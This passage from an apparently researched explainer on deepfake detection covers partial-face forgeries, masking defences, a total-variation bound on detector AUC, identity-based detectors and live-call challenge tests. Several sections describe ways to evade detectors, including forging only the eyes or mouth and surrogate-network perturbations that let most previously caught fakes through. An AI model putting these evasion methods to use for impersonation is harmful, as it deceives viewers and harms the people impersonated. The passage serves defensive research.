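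The attacker can also try again, which greatly raised the success rate in the tests by Mamede and colleagues. A platform can limit how many images each account submits, but an attacker can open more accounts.

### Forging a small part of the face

Forging less of the face usually leaves less evidence. For *RLDF*, Shukesh Reddy and Abhijit Das made full swaps with eight methods, then pasted only chosen parts of each swapped face back into the original frame. The table gives the AUCs of three existing detectors on two of the methods.

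| Swap method and detector | Eyes only | Eyes and nose | Eyes, nose and mouth | Full face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace, SBI | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| BlendFace, ProDet | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| BlendFace, Effort | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| E4S, SBI | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E4S, ProDet | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| E4S, Effort | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The eyes cover only about 5% of the face. With BlendFace, which leaves hardly any seam, forging the eyes alone lowered the AUC by 14 to 21 points compared with a full swap. With E4S, which leaves visible boundaries, all three detectors kept an AUC above 0.9. Forging a smaller region can also make the forgery easier to detect. Another detector, RECCE, had an AUC of 0.73 on eyes forged with GHOST, but only 0.65 on full swaps.

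Reddy and Das report an overall 10.5% drop in AUC, which is hard to interpret because nine of the 12 existing detectors had a higher average AUC on RLDF than on five older datasets. This may be because RLDF's real frames come from FaceForensics++, which they were all trained on. The comparison between regions is more reliable because it keeps the frames and swap methods the same.

Attackers who need to impersonate someone cannot shrink the forged region freely, because a target with only the source's eyes may not look like the source. But when a small forgery is enough, it is a particular problem for a detector that hides parts of the image. If a mask covers the whole forged region, the visible part of the image is genuine, so "real" is the correct label for it.

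Suppose a forged mouth is 60 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and the detector votes over vertical bands 19 pixels wide, as in derandomised smoothing. The mouth touches 60 + 19 − 1 = 78 of the 224 bands. Even if the network classifies every band perfectly, "real" wins the vote by 146 to 78.

A certificate against patches makes this worse. If the certified image is a genuine frame, the guarantee also covers a copy of that frame with a forged mouth, as long as the mouth fits inside the permitted patch. The detector is then guaranteed to classify the forgery as real. *PatchCleanser*'s double masking has the same consequence.

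A defender can avoid this by rejecting an image if any of its masked copies looks fake. That rule can catch small forgeries and makes it harder for a small patch to hide a large forgery, but it also causes more false alarms. If each of the 224 bands in a real image had an independent 0.1% chance of looking fake, the rule would reject about 20% of real images. Neighbouring bands overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a detector would still need to be very accurate on each band.

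### A limit on every detector

However good a detector is, its AUC depends on how much fakes differ from real images. Let P(x) be the probability that a real image is exactly x, and Q(x) the probability that a fake is exactly x. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible images. TV is 0 if real and fake images have identical distributions, and 1 if no image could come from both. It also equals the largest possible gap between the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real images it wrongly rejects.

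Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

They were studying text, but the result holds for any two distributions. If a detector rejects a share f of real images, the share of fakes it catches can be at most the smaller of f + TV and 1. AUC is the average share of fakes caught as f goes from 0 to 1, so averaging this limit gives the formula. No detector can have an AUC above 0.68 if TV is 0.2, or above 0.875 if TV is 0.5.

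Nobody knows TV for face swaps. Sadasivan and colleagues call it extremely challenging to estimate from a finite number of samples, even for text. But the formula also implies that TV is large if any detector has a high AUC. The best detector in the 2021 competition had an AUC of 0.94 on the final fakes, so TV must have been at least about 0.65 if the test images were representative. Those fakes differed clearly from real images, even though most detectors did poorly on them.

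Carlini and Farid's white-box attack lowered a detector's AUC to 0.0005. Reversing that detector's scores would give an AUC of 0.9995, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.97 between real images and the attacked fakes. The fakes were therefore still statistically very different from real images, even though this detector got them wrong. Reversing the scores would not be a useful defence, since the attacker could stop attacking, but a different detector might have caught those fakes easily.

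### Why masking cannot raise the limit

A mask can turn several different images into the same masked image y. The probability of y is then the sum of the probabilities of all the images that become y, so

|P′(y) − Q′(y)| ≤ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P′ and Q′ are the probabilities after masking and the sum runs over the images x that become y. Positive and negative differences may cancel in the sum on the left, but they cannot grow. Adding up over every y shows that TV after masking is no larger than TV before it.

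The same argument applies to random masks, provided the defender chooses them without knowing whether the image is real. It also applies to a detector that combines hundreds of masked copies, because every copy comes from the same submitted image. Masking can still improve detectors in practice, since they often fall well short of the limit. But no choice of masks will help if a generator brings TV close to zero.

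### Evidence that appears only in combination

The converse is false, because a generator can make every masked view look right without doing the same for the whole image. For example, suppose each image has only two patches, each either 0 or 1, and the patches always match in real images but are independent in fakes.

| Left and right patch | Share of real images | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
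| 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each patch on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in real and fake images alike. If a mask always hides one patch, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing. Scoring the patches separately and averaging the scores still gives an AUC of 0.5.

A detector that receives both patches can call an image fake whenever they differ. It catches half the fakes without rejecting any real images. The other half look exactly like real images, so each comparison between one of them and a real image is a tie, which counts as half a win. The AUC is therefore

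½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

TV is 0.5 here, so the formula's limit is 0.875. No detector can reach that limit in this example, because every image that could be real could also be fake.

A generator trained only against single-patch views would not learn to make two patches match, because it would need some views that show both. A defender should therefore be wary of masks that always hide most of the face, even if the detector classifies the visible part well.

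The limit also applies only to single images. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. If an account posts five independent two-patch fakes, the chance that all five have matching patches is 1/32, so a detector that compares patches would expose the account 97% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore give the defender more evidence, unless the attempts come from accounts the defender cannot link. Frames from one video add less evidence because they are not independent.

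### The inner and outer face

Many face swaps resemble the two-patch example. The outer face is a genuine image of the target, and a good enough generator could make the inner face look like a genuine image of the source. The remaining evidence would be that the two parts belong to different people, and masking either part would remove that evidence.

The Identity Consistency Transformer looks for a mismatch in identity between the inner and outer face. *Watch Out for the Confusing Faces* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a network trained only on real faces that produces an identity code for each part. A large distance between the codes suggests a swap. In the paper's comparison, the detector's AUC was 94.2% on the original Deepfakes method but only 79.7% on FaceShifter and 78.3% on the more recent SimSwap. The paper attributes the drop to newer methods leaving less mismatch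 between the two parts.

A generator can learn to reduce some kinds of mismatch. In *AOT*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to correct the lighting and skin colour of a swapped face, partly to provide harder training data for detectors. They trained it against a discriminator that received a mixture of pieces from the corrected face and the target's real face, and had to find the fake ones. Because the discriminator received the pieces together, it could use differences between them, which a detector limited to one piece could not. The corrected faces were closer to the target's overall appearance than those from the other blending and colour-transfer methods in the comparison.

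Identity is harder for an attacker to match than lighting. The attacker would need either a generator that also changes the outer face or a target who already looks like the source.

### After submission

The attacker cannot choose the random masks that a defender draws after an image arrives. However, the attacker can optimise the image to fool the detector on average across possible masks, and can submit again if a particular draw exposes the fake.

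The defender can also retrain the detector and recheck old images. A published fake stays the same, so rechecking may help a platform remove fakes that are still online. It comes too late for a live call or a false story that has already spread.

Platforms usually compress uploads, which mainly stops attacks that were not built to survive compression. Compression also removes evidence of forgery and, like masking, cannot increase TV. In tests by Duan and colleagues, RECCE's AUC fell from 97.51% on lightly compressed video to 78.00% on heavily compressed video. The AUC of their own detector, which relies on identity instead of fine texture, fell only from 99.35% to 98.04%.

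### Genuine photographs of the claimed person

An attacker cannot alter the genuine photographs that a defender already holds. A fake that impersonates someone also has to look like that person, or it fails even if the detector misses it. Identity-based detectors try to use both constraints.

One such detector, ID-Reveal, compares how facial landmarks move in a suspect video with how they move in genuine videos of the same person. Duan and colleagues describe it as mainly suited to reenactment, in which the face is the person's own but the movements come from someone else. The Identity Consistency Transformer can also use reference images. With ten per person, its AUC rose from 79.7% to 97.5% on FaceShifter and from 78.3% to 95.8% on SimSwap.

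Duan and colleagues' own detector is a face-identification network trained on ten genuine images of each person it protects. For a new image, the network gives a probability for each of those people. A swapped face tends to mix features of the source and the target, which lowers the highest probability, so the detector treats a low maximum as a sign of a swap. Its AUC on Celeb-DF was 99.33%, compared with 82.30% for the best conventional detector in the comparison, which was trained on real and fake faces from other data.

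The test probably overstates how well the method works. Duan and colleagues picked the ten training images at random from all of a person's frames, so the genuine test images could come from the same videos as the training images. A genuine photograph taken years later, or in very different light, could be harder to recognise and so more likely to be mistaken for a swap.

In one attack on the detector, the attacker knew the method but had neither the network's parameters nor its training images. Using public face-recognition networks as surrogates, the attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255 to bring the fake's identity code closer to that of a genuine photograph. With four surrogates, 98.60% of the fakes that the detector had previously caught got past it. Requiring a fake to resemble the source gave little protection because the attacker only had to increase the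 likeness measured by a network, and changes that are hard to see were enough.

As a defence, Duan and colleagues trained the network further while hiding the parts of the face it relied on most, using Wang and Deng's method to choose them. They also softened the training labels to make the network less confident about partly hidden faces. The table compares this defence with ordinary further training. All figures are percentages on Celeb-DF, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

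| Further training | AUC without attack | Public networks as surrogates | Surrogate trained like the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.79 | 59.91 | 62.55 |
| Hidden areas and softened labels | 95.78 | 37.64 | 58.39 |

This is unusually direct evidence about erasing, because the two networks had the same design and data. When the attacker used public networks, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points. Softened labels explain part of that drop, since they lowered the rate to 52.29% on their own. Hiding alone lowered the rate to 17.69%, but the AUC without an attack fell to 90.94%.

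Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker trained a surrogate in the same way as the detector. The attack then succeeded 58.39% of the time, only four percentage points less than against a detector with ordinary training. Duan and colleagues did not test a white-box attacker, who would probably succeed more often.

The result also suggests that keeping an erasing scheme secret may be more useful than the experiments on ordinary pictures implied. Copying the detector's training gained the attacker almost 21 points when that training involved hidden areas, compared with less than three when it was ordinary. The gain could be smaller elsewhere, because this is one experiment on one dataset and the attacker's surrogate had trained on some of the same people as the detector.

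A defender can use reference photographs to protect a politician or a platform's registered users, but not someone they have no pictures of. Viewers who have never met the person being impersonated may also accept a poor likeness.

### Asking a live caller to cover their face

Asking a caller to put a hand over their face can add evidence, whereas a digital mask cannot. If the call is fake, the generator must draw a face around an obstruction that the attacker did not choose. The proof about masking does not apply here, because the request makes the caller produce new images, which may increase the difference between genuine and fake ones.

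*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this kind of test for suspicious calls, with requests such as pressing on the nose or turning around. Mittal and colleagues then recorded 47 people performing eight requests and used three live systems to impersonate them. Two of the systems swapped faces, and the third animated a picture of the impersonated person. Human viewers distinguished genuine from fake videos with an AUC of 88.6%, and the team's automatic score reached 80.1%. Two existing detectors performed near chance, at 50.0% and 53.7%.

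The most effective request was to cover the face with a hand. The automatic score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the fake gets worse, averaged 13.0 without a request and 91.4 with this one. Most of that increase came from hands that didn't appear properly in the fake. Only 6% to 11% of the fakes passed the check that a hand was covering the face.

These systems were poorly prepared for the test. The most realistic one had been trained on footage of each person sitting naturally and facing the camera, with nothing in front of the face. Mittal and colleagues therefore trained a stronger version on more varied footage and added a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. This took about three weeks and required plenty of footage of the person to be impersonated. The new version handled most of the requests, especially those to cover the face.

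The defender can respond by making several requests. After four in a row, both the viewers' scores and the automatic scores for the stronger version rose to nearly 90%. These scores are useful only if they stay much lower for genuine callers, but in the earlier test a request had already raised the viewers' scores for genuine videos by 12%.

More recent live tests suggest that covering the face is no longer the best request. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 108 sessions with six people. Of these, 36 were genuine and 72 used one of two public face-swap tools. One tool uses a model trained in advance for a particular identity, and the other works from a few reference photos. The caller held still for two seconds, then carried out a random series of requests. The table gives the AUCs of an existing detector that had not been trained on either tool.

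| Request | Tool with a trained identity | Tool with reference photos |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With the reference-photo tool, covering the face made the swap harder to detect than holding still did. The 95% interval for the drop in detection was 0.017 to 0.180. It was the only one of eight intervals that excluded zero, and Firc and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so the result could be chance. The drop may also have come from the tool's component for preserving objects in front of the face, which was on in every session, or from the hand hiding some of the forged face.

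The AUC was 0.988 when averaged over all the requests in a session, compared with 0.878 for holding still. The recordings of callers holding still were shorter, so some of that gain may come from having more video to average.

The detector also used response time as evidence, because live swapping adds a delay. Response time best distinguished attacks from genuine sessions when callers had to cover part of the face, with an AUC of 0.800 on its own. An attacker could shorten the delay with faster hardware, and a slow connection could make a genuine caller look suspicious. The complete system, which combined several signals and required callers to finish every request in time, missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.
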